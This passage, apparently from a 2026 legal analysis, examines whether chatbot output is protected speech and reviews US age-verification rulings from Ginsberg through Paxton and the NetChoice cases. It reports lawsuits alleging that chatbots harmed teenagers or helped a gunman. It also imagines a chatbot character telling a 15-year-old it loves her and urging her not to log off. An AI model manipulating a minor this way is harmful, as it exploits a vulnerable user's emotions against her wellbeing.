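*Moody* also supplies the main counter-argument. The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection may depend on how much a human decides. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their choice. But it may be different, she wrote, if the algorithm just shows people whatever it predicts they will like, or if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to work out which posts qualify. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this last case.

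Calvert disputes this in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). Barrett was writing about platforms that sort other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces new text. Calvert also notes, correctly, that the rights at stake in *Garcia* belonged to the users, so it was odd to ask whether the company had made an editorial decision. Conway had just held that the company was standing in for its users, and their right to read something does not obviously depend on whether the company exercised editorial judgment. Barrett's question is still the right one for a company that says the output is its own expression.

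In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976, California's law on addictive social media feeds, from which Adam's Law borrows one of its age checks. He found that Meta, YouTube and TikTok had failed to show that their personalised feeds were expressive, because relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment". It was the second time he had declined to block the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Mike Masnick, a longtime critic of such laws, objects in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) that judges are building doctrine on a footnote and on one justice's unanswered questions. His description is fair, and there is little authority on either side.

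Courts will probably have to judge developers' choices one at a time. A company that instructs its chatbot to refuse racist jokes has made a decision about a message, while one that trains its chatbot to say whatever keeps people typing looks more like the platforms in Davila's case. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, took this position on the panel, saying that some of what developers do is expressive and "a lot" of it is not.

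Companies also have a practical reason to avoid this argument. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most liability for information that someone else provides. The more a company insists that a chatbot's words are its own editorial expression, the harder it is to argue that they came from someone else. The National Law Review wrote in May 2026 that the Section 230 defense was already highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies, because plaintiffs were targeting design features.

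### The user's right to read and to write

Barthold emphasizes the user's rights over the company's. He told the panel that an American has a right to read Aristotle, even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. A state also cannot get around the First Amendment by targeting the tools of speech. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), and Barthold compares a language model to a video camera, another tool that is not a person.

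The strength of a user's free speech claim depends on what the user is doing. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter to a newspaper and signs it has adopted the words as their own, so a law that takes away the chatbot burdens that person's speech. Someone who asks why the Roman Republic fell is looking for information, as they might in a library. Even in a romantic role-play, the user writes one side of the conversation. Ruane argues that users do more than receive information, because their questions help to develop it.

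The obvious reply, which Conway's order contains, is that a right to receive speech exists only if the thing received is speech. The listener's right therefore cannot by itself prove that a chatbot's output qualifies. That output also differs from Aristotle's writing because a chatbot does not mean what it writes.

One problem with denying protection to chatbot output is that a state could ban a chatbot's summary of its abortion law for almost any reason, even though the First Amendment would protect a pamphlet with the same wording. Iorio, who favors a good deal of regulation, says officials' wish to control what information people see is probably the largest danger in this area. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, gives the same concern as his main reason for treating output as speech rather than conduct. Salib's middle position would reduce the danger but not remove it, since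 a state would still have to justify its law under some heightened standard.

The argument from users' right to read seems the strongest one for protection. It does not require finding a message that the developer intended, and it fits how most people use chatbots. It also bears most directly on age checks, because the adults who must pass a check are the people whose right to read is in question.

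### The comparison with video games

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court reasoned that video games communicate ideas through familiar devices such as characters, dialogue and plot, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Calvert argues that the same is true of chatbot characters. California had said that games were different because the player shapes the action. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been shaping the story since at least 1969.

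The comparison fails because people write the lines in an adventure book or a conventional game, and the reader or player only picks a path among them, whereas nobody at Character.AI wrote the messages that Setzer received. Not every game is protected speech, either. Conway cited *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), in which a Connecticut judge said that a game amounting to a digitized pinball machine would not be. Calvert replies that software has long determined how game characters respond to players, and that using AI for this will not stop games from being speech. That may well be right, but it assumes an answer to the question that Conway asked.

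The analogy also fits some chatbots better than others. A role-playing service has characters and plots, but ChatGPT explaining fractions would be closer to a textbook.

FIRE appeals to a broader tradition of giving each new medium the same protection as the printing press, but courts have sometimes been slow to do so. In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that constitutional protection for free speech did not cover films, and it did not reverse itself until 1952. This history illustrates FIRE's warning about early defaults, but it is also a reason not to count on judges to get the first cases right.

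### Output as product design

Plaintiffs may be able to avoid this dispute by arguing that the harm came from how the company designed its product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in video games, films and internet material that had allegedly led a teenager to kill. But the app that delivers the ideas can count as a product. Conway relied on a Florida case in which the plaintiff was struck by a driver using Lyft's ride-hailing app. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint was about its distracting design.

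She held that Character.AI was likewise a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expression within it. The alleged defects she listed included the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

A chatbot's design is hard to separate from its words because the product is made of words. One way to test a claimed defect is to ask whether it can be described without mentioning what the chatbot wrote. A missing age check and a missing button for reporting problems both pass easily. The human mannerisms mostly fail, since they consist of things like typing "uhm" to seem nervous. Calvert goes further and says that, however the plaintiff framed it, the case comes down to whether a chatbot's words caused harm.

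A family's safest claim may therefore be that a company did nothing to find out which users were children. Enough verdicts for families on that claim would push companies to check ages even if no legislature required it. Companies could still object that the verdicts burden adults' access to speech.

### The cases since Garcia

None of the later lawsuits appears to have produced a ruling on whether chatbot output is speech. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California, the parents of Adam Raine argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) sets out this theory. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI disputes the cause of Raine's death. It says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before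 he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

In February 2026, California judge Stephen Murphy ordered that *Raine* be coordinated with at least eight similar suits so that one court can decide the issues they share (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). As of May, the National Law Review listed the First Amendment among the questions the court still had to address. The court may not reach that question soon. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and if the judge agrees that it is not a product, the product liability claims could fail without a ruling on speech.

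Federal courts have been no quicker to decide. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause a wrongful death case over two deaths, but the ruling concerned overlap with the state proceedings (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University looks more likely to produce an answer. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, saying it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October the widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), so the judge may have to rule on the question.

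State governments have mostly framed their cases so that it matters less whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). It mainly alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. It also accuses the company of collecting minors' data without meaningful parental oversight (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). People at OpenAI wrote the assurances, so a court can decide whether they were deceptive without deciding anything about the chatbot's output.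 The negligence and product claims are more vulnerable to a free speech defense.

Florida has asked a court to make OpenAI comply with the state's consumer protection law, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Such an order could change how ChatGPT treats minors, depending on its wording. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states that sued in October share lawyers and large passages of text but filed separately, so different judges could reach different conclusions about the same allegations.

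A company may also bring the question to court by suing first. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to make people appear undressed. In *strict scrutiny*, a page of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis call such tools bad and the law unconstitutionally broad. The case concerns images, but it raises much the same question of whether anyone is speaking through an AI system.

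### What a state could regulate anyway

If the Supreme Court ruled that chatbot output is speech, legislatures could still regulate it in several ways. Ruane made this point on the panel, saying that the First Amendment "has never been absolute" and that the harder argument will be over which restrictions it permits.

- Some speech has little or no protection, whoever produces it. This includes incitement to imminent violence, true threats, obscenity, fraud, defamation and sexual images of children. States can also keep from minors sexual material that is obscene for them.
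- Companies' false or misleading advertising has no protection, so claims that a chatbot is safe for children remain open to challenge. The same may go for a service that passes off a character as a licensed therapist. Garcia's claim for deceptive trade practices survived partly on such allegations.
- States can require businesses to disclose plain facts in their advertising. Companies might dispute whether that principle covers a notice inside a conversation, but "you are talking to an AI" is about as factual and uncontroversial as a notice can be.
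- Rules about collecting, keeping and selling users' data mostly apply regardless of what a chatbot tells anyone.
- When a chatbot acts as an agent and, say, buys the wrong plane ticket, the purchase is conduct and ordinary contract and consumer law can deal with it.

A law that restricts fully protected speech can also survive if it satisfies strict scrutiny, though few do.

Some of these categories are harder to use when the speech has no human author. Incitement requires intent, and a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts don't recognise a state of mind in a language model, so plaintiffs must show that the company had the required one. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over allegedly false statements from its AI tools, and *Defamation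 by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes the theory of malice in that case as "sensational". To defeat a First Amendment defense, plaintiffs argue that nobody meant the chatbot's words, but the same argument can help the company at trial.

An age-check requirement does not belong on the list above. It puts a condition on every adult who wants to use the chatbot, though it bans no category of speech and misleads no one. If the chatbot's output is speech, or if the user's side of the conversation is enough to bring in the First Amendment, the law's constitutionality depends on how heavy a burden a state may place on adults to protect children.

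## When may a state make adults prove their age?

Until June 2025 the Supreme Court had never upheld a law that made adults prove their age before they could see lawful material online. It had twice ruled against federal laws that exposed website owners to prosecution but gave them a defense if they checked ages. Then, by six votes to three, it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. States will rely on that decision to defend age checks for chatbots, but the Court's reasoning starts from an old rule about sexual material, and most of what chatbots produce is not sexual.

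### Obscene for minors only

In October 1965, a Long Island shopkeeper named Ginsberg sold four "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. New York made it a crime to sell anyone under 17 pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors". To count as harmful, a picture had to appeal mainly to minors' prurient interest, offend adult standards of what is suitable for minors, and have no redeeming social importance for them. Ginsberg could still legally sell the same magazines to anyone aged 17 or over.

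The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). Obscenity has no constitutional protection, and Justice William Brennan reasoned that a state may adjust the definition of obscenity for younger readers. New York's legislators had declared that such magazines impaired the moral development of the young. Brennan thought it "very doubtful" that this was an accepted scientific fact, but because the magazines counted as obscene for minors, he required only that the legislators' belief not be irrational.

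The law excused sellers who made an honest mistake about a buyer's age after a reasonable effort to check it, which gave shopkeepers a reason to ask for proof. Ginsberg objected that the law did not specify how much effort was reasonable, but the Court dismissed this as meritless. The Court did not discuss the adult customers who would have to show proof.

### Two laws for the early internet

Congress tried to apply the same idea to the internet in the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a crime to send minors "indecent" messages or to display patently offensive ones where minors could see them. Publishers who checked ages, for instance by asking for a credit card, had a defense. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, and in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Court struck these provisions down under strict scrutiny. According to the summary in the ACLU's *Supreme Court Decision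 Striking Down the CDA*, the law suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. The government had not proved that gentler measures, such as parental-control software, would be less effective.

The age-check defense was of little use to most publishers, because in many cases no technology could keep minors out without keeping adults out too. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought this might change. In her separate opinion in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, catalogued by the O'Connor Institute, she compared the law to zoning. She thought a state could create adults-only areas online if adults could still get in and minors had no right to the material there.

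Congress responded with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) of 1998. It covered only commercial websites, and only material harmful to minors under a test much like New York's. The penalty was up to six months in prison and a $50,000 fine, and checking ages was again a defense. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004, reproduced by FindLaw), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for a five-justice majority that lower courts had been right to block the law while the case proceeded.

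Kennedy's main reason was that filters seemed to be a less restrictive means. A filter blocks material on the family's own computer. Adults without children don't need one, and parents can switch it off, so neither has to identify themselves to a website. Filters might also work better than age checks. One witness estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, beyond COPA's reach, and a minor with a credit card could pass a check. A commission set up by Congress scored filters at 6.5 or 7.4 for effectiveness, depending on the type, against 5.9 for adult identification systems and 5.5 for credit cards. Under strict scrutiny the government had to show that filters were less effective, and it had not done so. Kennedy added that the evidence was five years old and that the government could still prove its case at trial, but it never did, and COPA never took effect.

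### Violent games and parents' permission

California tried to extend the *Ginsberg* approach from sex to violence by banning the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, using a definition modelled on the one for obscenity. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia explained that New York had only moved the boundary of an existing category of unprotected speech, whereas California wanted to create a new category that applied only to children. He added that the country had no tradition of keeping violent stories from the young, citing Hansel and Gretel, in which the children kill their captor by baking her in an oven.

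California therefore faced strict scrutiny. Its studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and very small effects, and its own expert had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer cited a federal report that about 20% of under-17s could still buy mature-rated games. Scalia replied that some gap in compliance is unavoidable and that a state has no compelling interest in closing each remaining percentage point.

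California argued that the ban also helped parents, because children would need an adult to buy the games for them. Scalia doubted that a state may punish someone for conveying protected speech to a child just in case the parents disapprove. In a footnote, he allowed that a state might make concert promoters turn away children whose parents had told the promoters that their children could not attend. He distinguished this from requiring permission in advance, because a state could then demand permission before a teenager attended a political rally or a church. Adam's Law lets only a linked parent relax a child's chatbot settings, which is closer to requiring permission in advance, at least where a setting limits what the child can read or say.

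Justice Clarence Thomas dissented in *Brown* because he believed that minors have no right to speak or be spoken to without their parents' consent. Fourteen years later, he wrote the majority opinion in the Texas case.

### What Texas required

Texas's HB 1181, passed in 2023, applies to any commercial entity that knowingly and intentionally publishes material on a website if more than one-third of that material is sexual material harmful to minors. Its definition of harmful material has the same three parts as New York's old one, updated to follow the modern test for obscenity. A covered site must verify that visitors are at least 18, either itself or through an outside company, using government-issued identification or "transactional data", meaning records of things like a job or a mortgage. A site that does not comply risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors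 gain access as a result. At least 21 other states had similar laws by the time of the ruling.

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the pornography industry, brought a facial challenge to the Texas law with several site operators and a performer. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to use filters. A federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court majority rejected both standards and chose intermediate scrutiny.

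### Why the majority called the burden incidental

Thomas began with the rule from *Ginsberg* that a state may keep from minors any speech that is obscene for them. He then argued that a power to do something includes the ordinary means of doing it. Texas asks for proof of age from people who want to buy alcohol, tobacco, lottery tickets or fireworks, get a handgun license, marry or vote. Most states require it for sexual material sold in shops, and the challengers conceded those rules were almost certainly constitutional. Thomas concluded that no one, adult or child, has a right to see material that is obscene for minors without first proving their age.

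Adults do have a right to see the material, though, and he accepted that an age check burdens that right. He called the burden incidental, reasoning that Texas was regulating getting the material without proving one's age, which is unprotected, and only indirectly affecting adults' right to see it. He compared the law to the ban on destroying draft cards that the Court upheld in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). That ban also stopped protesters from burning their cards, but it was aimed at the destruction of government documents.

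Thomas also said he avoided strict scrutiny because few laws survive it. In free speech cases, he wrote, the Court had only once found that a law properly subject to strict scrutiny satisfied it, in a case about support for foreign terrorist groups. He thought that applying the same test to age checks would also endanger the rules for shops. He rejected the rational-basis review that Texas wanted because it would let a state pass off censorship as child protection. Texas conceded that it could not demand an affidavit from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age, and Thomas thought intermediate scrutiny would prevent that kind of abuse.

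The choice of standard decided the case because, under intermediate scrutiny, Texas did not have to use the least restrictive means. The argument about filters that had defeated COPA therefore no longer mattered, even though Thomas was willing to assume that filters work as well as age checks or better. The law could also leave out social media and search engines, where children can find pornography too, because a state may deal with part of a problem.

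### The earlier cases

The Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws in *Reno* and *Ashcroft*, but Thomas wrote that those laws were bans and HB 1181 is not. The Communications Decency Act offered a defense that most publishers could not use. Under COPA, a prosecutor could charge a publisher who had checked every visitor's age, and the publisher would have to prove at trial that it had done so. Under HB 1181, Texas must prove that the site did not check.

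He also noted that the government in *Ashcroft* had not disputed the standard, so the Court had no reason to examine it closely, and that both cases concerned a much smaller internet. In 1999, only two in five American households were online. By 2024, 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone.

The point about *Ashcroft* is the most persuasive of these, because a court that accepts a standard the parties agree on has not really decided what the standard should be. The distinction between bans and age checks is weaker, because a publisher that checked ages could keep publishing under either law. The chance of having to prove in court that it had checked seems a small difference on which to base a lower standard.

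### Privacy and the choice of method

The challengers argued that many adults would stay away from a pornographic site rather than identify themselves to it. Thomas answered in one paragraph that visitors deal only with the site or the company that checks ages for it, and that both "have every incentive to assure users of their privacy". He added that pornography has always carried a stigma, and that this has never exempted the industry from regulation.

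Thomas approved the two methods in HB 1181 because gambling sites, car rental firms and some pornographic sites already used them. The two sides disagreed about whether the law also allows face scans, which the challengers considered better for privacy, and he left that unresolved. Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive method, so it was enough that its methods were legitimate and not excessively burdensome.

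Neither opinion addresses how often a check mistakes an adult for a minor. Such errors may be rare with passports, but they are much more common with the face scans and age inference that chatbot companies use. Thomas wrote that a website operator, unlike a store clerk, cannot look at visitors and estimate their ages. Age-estimation software tries to do this, so a court reviewing a law that permits such software would need evidence the justices did not have.

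### The dissent

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Texas has a compelling interest in keeping pornography from children. She would still have applied strict scrutiny, because the law covers speech that adults have a right to see and singles it out by its content. The Court had applied strict scrutiny in four earlier cases, *Reno*, *Ashcroft*, one about telephone sex lines and one about cable television.

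The cable case, *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), is the most awkward for the majority. The law in that case confined sexual channels to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The Court said this was not a complete ban, but that content-based burdens must meet the same test as bans. Thomas responded that the law had banned a large share of adult programming and that it covered "indecent" speech, a broader and better protected category than speech obscene for minors.

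Kagan called the majority's main step circular, since the majority held that the check does not directly burden adults' rights because those rights never included freedom from the check. She also thought *O'Brien* was the wrong model, because a law about draft cards regulates conduct and affects speech only occasionally, while HB 1181 applies only to speech. She rejected the comparison with showing identification at the door of a club, because a website receives a record of who someone is and what they want to watch, which it might sell, lose to hackers or have to hand over under a subpoena. The trial court found that checks cost sites at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors, and one large operator had already left Texas.

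The charge of circularity is logically fair. The majority relies instead on history, since states have long required proof of age for sexual material in shops and nobody challenged those rules. But a shop assistant who glances at a licence keeps no copy, and the majority's only answer to that difference is that companies want to reassure their customers.

The majority and Kagan's dissent were closer in practice than their language suggests. Kagan thought HB 1181 might well survive strict scrutiny, because filters may be less effective than age checks. But she would have made Texas show that no equally effective method, including another kind of age check, would burden adults less. The majority's standard lets a state require a passport even if a more private check would work as well.

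### What the decision covers

The holding is fairly narrow. A state may make a commercial website verify that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is obscene for minors, and it may insist on identification or transactional data. The challengers had asked for a preliminary injunction against the whole law, so the Court decided only that HB 1181 was probably constitutional on its face. Footnotes leave several questions open:

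- whether the material must be obscene for a 17-year-old or only for some younger child
- whether a site must check ages for all its content or only for the sexual part
- whether requiring checks for the non-sexual part would be unconstitutional.

The biggest open question is whether a state may require age checks for speech that minors have a right to receive. Thomas derived the power to check ages from the state's power to keep certain speech from minors, so his argument does not apply to speech the state cannot keep from them. In another footnote, he agreed with Kagan that for fully protected speech, the level of scrutiny is the same whether a law bans the speech or only burdens it. A law that makes people prove their age before reading about suicide or politics, because of the subject, should therefore face strict scrutiny, as California's law did in *Brown*.

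A content-neutral law could still get intermediate scrutiny without relying on *Paxton*. It would be harder to justify than HB 1181, though, because a court would have to count the burden on minors' rights as well as adults'. States can also quote Thomas's remarks about voting, marriage and guns to argue that a check may accompany any valid age limit. That is probably right, but they would still have to show that the age limit is valid.

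Commentators disagree about how far the ruling will spread. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Constitutional Law Leading Case* on the decision expects a limited impact, because no other kind of content is protected for adults and unprotected for minors. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* criticizes the Court for applying different tiers of scrutiny to bans and burdens on speech. AEI's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* describes a new exception to strict scrutiny that could erode free speech rights unless lower courts confine the case to its facts. The *Harvard Law Review* has the better reading of the opinion, but judges, who have had to consider age checks for other kinds of speech since June 2025, may not follow it.

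### A chatbot that offers sexual role-play

Suppose a state requires a company to verify that users are adults before they exchange sexually explicit messages with invented characters. The state should win a legal challenge even if a chatbot's output is speech, and would win easily if it is not. Such laws can cover text as well as pictures. The New York law in *Ginsberg* also covered detailed written accounts of sexual excitement, and HB 1181 covers material that "describes" sexual acts. A service built for erotic conversation would probably meet all three parts of the definition. If it does, minors have no right to use it, so the state may require everyone to prove their age.

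The privacy objection is stronger than it was in the Texas case, because a role-play service has what users wrote about their own desires, while a pornographic site may have a record of which videos they watched. A court applying *Paxton* would probably still uphold the law, because a state does not have to choose the most private method of checking age.

The analogy to websites starts to fail when the state has to define which chatbots its law covers. A court can at least ask whether a third of a website's pages and videos are sexual, but a chatbot has no fixed stock of content to measure. Suppose that 1% of a general assistant's replies are sexually explicit and that nearly all of them go to 2% of its users. If those users chat as much as everyone else, about half of the replies they receive are explicit, well over Texas's one-third threshold, while the service as a whole is far below it.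 The overall share could also change with the next software update.

A state could drop the one-third rule. Thomas treated it as a reasonable way to leave out social media and did not make it a condition of the law's validity. But a law with no threshold that required an age check for the whole service would make adults show identification to get help with a tax form, and would shut teenagers out of algebra help that they have a right to receive. On a facial challenge, those applications might well outweigh the legitimate ones.

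The better course is to require an age check only when a user asks for explicit role-play. This suits chatbots better than most websites because a company can filter each reply. But the filter has to apply the legal definition of material that is obscene for minors, which depends on whether a work "taken as a whole" appeals to prurient interest and lacks serious value for minors. A judge can read a whole magazine, but it is unclear whether the work in a chatbot conversation is a single reply, an evening's chat or a story that has run for months. A filter set to catch everything explicit would also block a 16-year-old's questions about contraception or an account of a sexual assault, neither of which is obscene for minors.

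Romance without explicit sex is outside the *Ginsberg* rule. A chatbot character that tells a 15-year-old it loves her and asks her not to log off may do more harm than the magazines in that case, but nothing it has written is obscene. Of the 12 features that New York's Article 48 restricts, only sexually explicit material comes close to the speech at issue in *Paxton*. New York will have to show that it may keep the others from minors before it can rely on the power to check anyone's age.

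## How have courts treated age checks for lawful speech since 2025?

Trial judges have mostly blocked laws that make people prove their age, or get a parent's permission, before they use social media or an app store. But federal appeals courts, each of which covers a group of states called a circuit, have let several of these laws take effect. These cases are more relevant to a chatbot that answers questions than *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which concerned pornography, because social media and apps carry news, jokes and arguments that minors have a right to see.

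The Supreme Court has not ruled on the merits of any of these laws, but it has twice declined to block one while the lawsuit continued. NetChoice, which brought many of the suits, described the state of the litigation in an August 2026 court filing (Lehotsky, Maltz and colleagues, *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate*, 2026). The table shows where the laws discussed most below stood at that time.

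| Law | Main requirement | Trial court | Appeals court | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana SB 162 | Age checks; parental consent under 16 | Blocked it permanently, December 2025 | Fifth Circuit, awaiting argument | No |
| Virginia SB 854 | One hour a day for under-16s unless a parent changes it | Blocked it, February 2026 | Fourth Circuit, awaiting argument | No |
| Texas SB 2420 | Age checks by app stores; parental consent under 18 | Blocked it, December 2025 | Fifth Circuit lifted the block | Yes |
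| Mississippi HB 1126 | Age checks; parental consent under 18 | Blocked it, June 2025 | Fifth Circuit lifted the block; heard argument February 2026 | Yes |
| Florida HB 3 | No accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Blocked it, June 2025 | Eleventh Circuit lifted the block; heard argument March 2026 | Yes |
| Ohio HB 33 | Parental consent under 16 | Blocked it permanently, April 2025 | Sixth Circuit reversed, then put its ruling on hold | No |

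Trial judges have also blocked similar laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Nebraska and Utah.

### The rulings against the laws

A Louisiana law required social media companies with at least five million account holders to make commercially reasonable efforts to check the ages of their Louisiana users, and required parental consent for account holders under 16. In *NetChoice v. Murrill*, Judge John deGravelles found the law content-based and applied strict scrutiny. The law failed because it restricted too much speech in some respects and too little in others to fit the state's aim. Most of this case law consists of preliminary injunctions, but his order is a final judgment, which Louisiana has appealed.

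Texas SB 2420 requires app stores, such as Apple's and Google's, to verify which of four age groups a person belongs to when they open an account. A minor needs a parent's consent for each download or purchase, and app developers receive the user's age group. Judge Robert Pitman applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law on 23 December 2025, nine days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's consent before a child could enter, and again before the child could buy a book.

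The comparison fits because the check comes before the user has chosen anything to read. An adult has to pass it even to download a weather app. The law also covers chatbots, although Texas did not write it for them. A 17-year-old needs a parent's consent to install ChatGPT, and OpenAI learns that the user is a minor. That knowledge triggers duties under many of the state chatbot laws.

Virginia's SB 854 limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media service unless a parent changed the limit. Platforms had to use a commercially reasonable method to identify those users, and a screen asking for a date of birth would be enough. Judge Patricia Giles treated the law as content-based because it exempted services made up mainly of news, sports, entertainment or shopping, and she applied strict scrutiny. She blocked it on 27 February 2026, writing that states generally have no authority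 to block minors' access to protected speech. She also held that even an effective law fails if a less restrictive alternative exists. The time limits for children in Adam's Law could face the same objection.

### The laws that took effect anyway

Mississippi's law requires social media services to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify users' ages and to get a parent's consent for anyone under 18. A trial judge blocked the law, but in July 2025 the Fifth Circuit lifted the block without giving reasons. On 14 August, the Supreme Court refused NetChoice's request to restore the block.

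Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the refusal but thought the law was probably unconstitutional. He wrote in a short concurrence in *NetChoice v. Fitch* (Kavanaugh, 2025) that NetChoice was likely to succeed on the merits but had not shown that the balance of harms favored it "at this time". He was the only justice to write an opinion, and his view is not binding. But he had joined the majority in *Paxton* seven weeks earlier, so he evidently does not think that decision covers social media. If the three dissenters in *Paxton* agree with him, challengers need one more vote for a majority.

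The refusal had practical effects. Bluesky, a small social network, blocked all users in Mississippi, adults included, rather than comply.

Florida bars children under 14 from accounts on certain social media platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. The law covers platforms based on how heavily children use them and on features such as infinite scrolling and autoplaying video. In November 2025 a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit let the law take effect, applying intermediate scrutiny because those criteria do not depend on what anyone posts. Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented, arguing that the law stops many minors from speaking online at all.

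The Fifth Circuit then let Texas enforce its app store law. According to ITIF's *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), which opposed the law, the judges treated much of the speech as commercial and applied intermediate scrutiny. Commercial speech normally means speech that proposes a transaction, such as advertising. An app's store listing fits that definition, but most apps do not, just as a novel is not an advertisement because a shop sells it. If courts accept this theory in the full appeal, states could justify age checks on almost any speech people get through a store.

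In June 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas (SEAT) asked the Supreme Court to block Texas's age-check law for app stores (CCIA's *Emergency Application for Vacatur*, 2026; SEAT's *Application to Vacate Stay of PI*, 2026). CCIA pointed to the parental controls and age ratings that its members already provide. The Court turned both groups down on 6 July (ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026), so Texas can enforce the law while the lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). The refusals did not decide whether the law is constitutional, but Texans have to pass the checks in the meantime.

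### Ohio's law and the three opinions

Ohio has won the most important appeal so far. Its law covers services where users socialise and post, if those services target children or can expect children to use them. Companies must get a parent's verifiable consent before contracting with a child under 16, or deny the child access. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had struck the law down, but the panel's three judges each wrote separately and agreed on little (Clay, Batchelder and Ritz, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, 2026).

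| | Judge Clay | Judge Batchelder | Judge Ritz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can NetChoice rely on minors' rights? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the law content-based? | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Is there enough evidence to judge the whole law? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it survive strict scrutiny? | Yes | Did not decide | No |
| Who should win? | Ohio | Ohio | NetChoice |

Judge Eric Clay is the only one of the three judges to conclude that the law survives strict scrutiny. He wrote that it burdens the platforms' own expression, since they choose which posts to show, but he called a parental consent requirement a "marginal burden" aimed precisely at children's unsupervised use of services that harm them. He added that he was not endorsing state censorship of information about American history or medical services.

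Judge Alice Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge without evidence about everything the law covers, which *Moody v. NetChoice* requires. Ohio's law might apply to private messaging as well as to curated feeds, and it could be constitutional for one but not the other. The parties had agreed to skip discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other. After the Supreme Court decided *Moody*, the trial judge asked whether to reopen discovery, and NetChoice said that the existing record was enough.

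The ruling is less useful to defenders of age checks than it looks, because Ohio's law does not require them. The state's lawyer called it a "self-reporting statute" and told the trial judge that companies would not have to verify ages "if the child fibs". Adults therefore do not have to prove their age, and no judge had to weigh how a check would burden them. A 15-year-old can also get around the law by claiming to be 16.

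Ohio cannot enforce the law yet. In August the Sixth Circuit put its ruling on hold while NetChoice seeks Supreme Court review. If NetChoice files in time, the hold will last until the justices dispose of the case (*NetChoice, LLC v. David Yost*, 2026). On 23 October MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) still described the petition as upcoming, so the justices are unlikely to decide before 2027 whether to hear the case.

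### Texas HB 18: filters, not age checks

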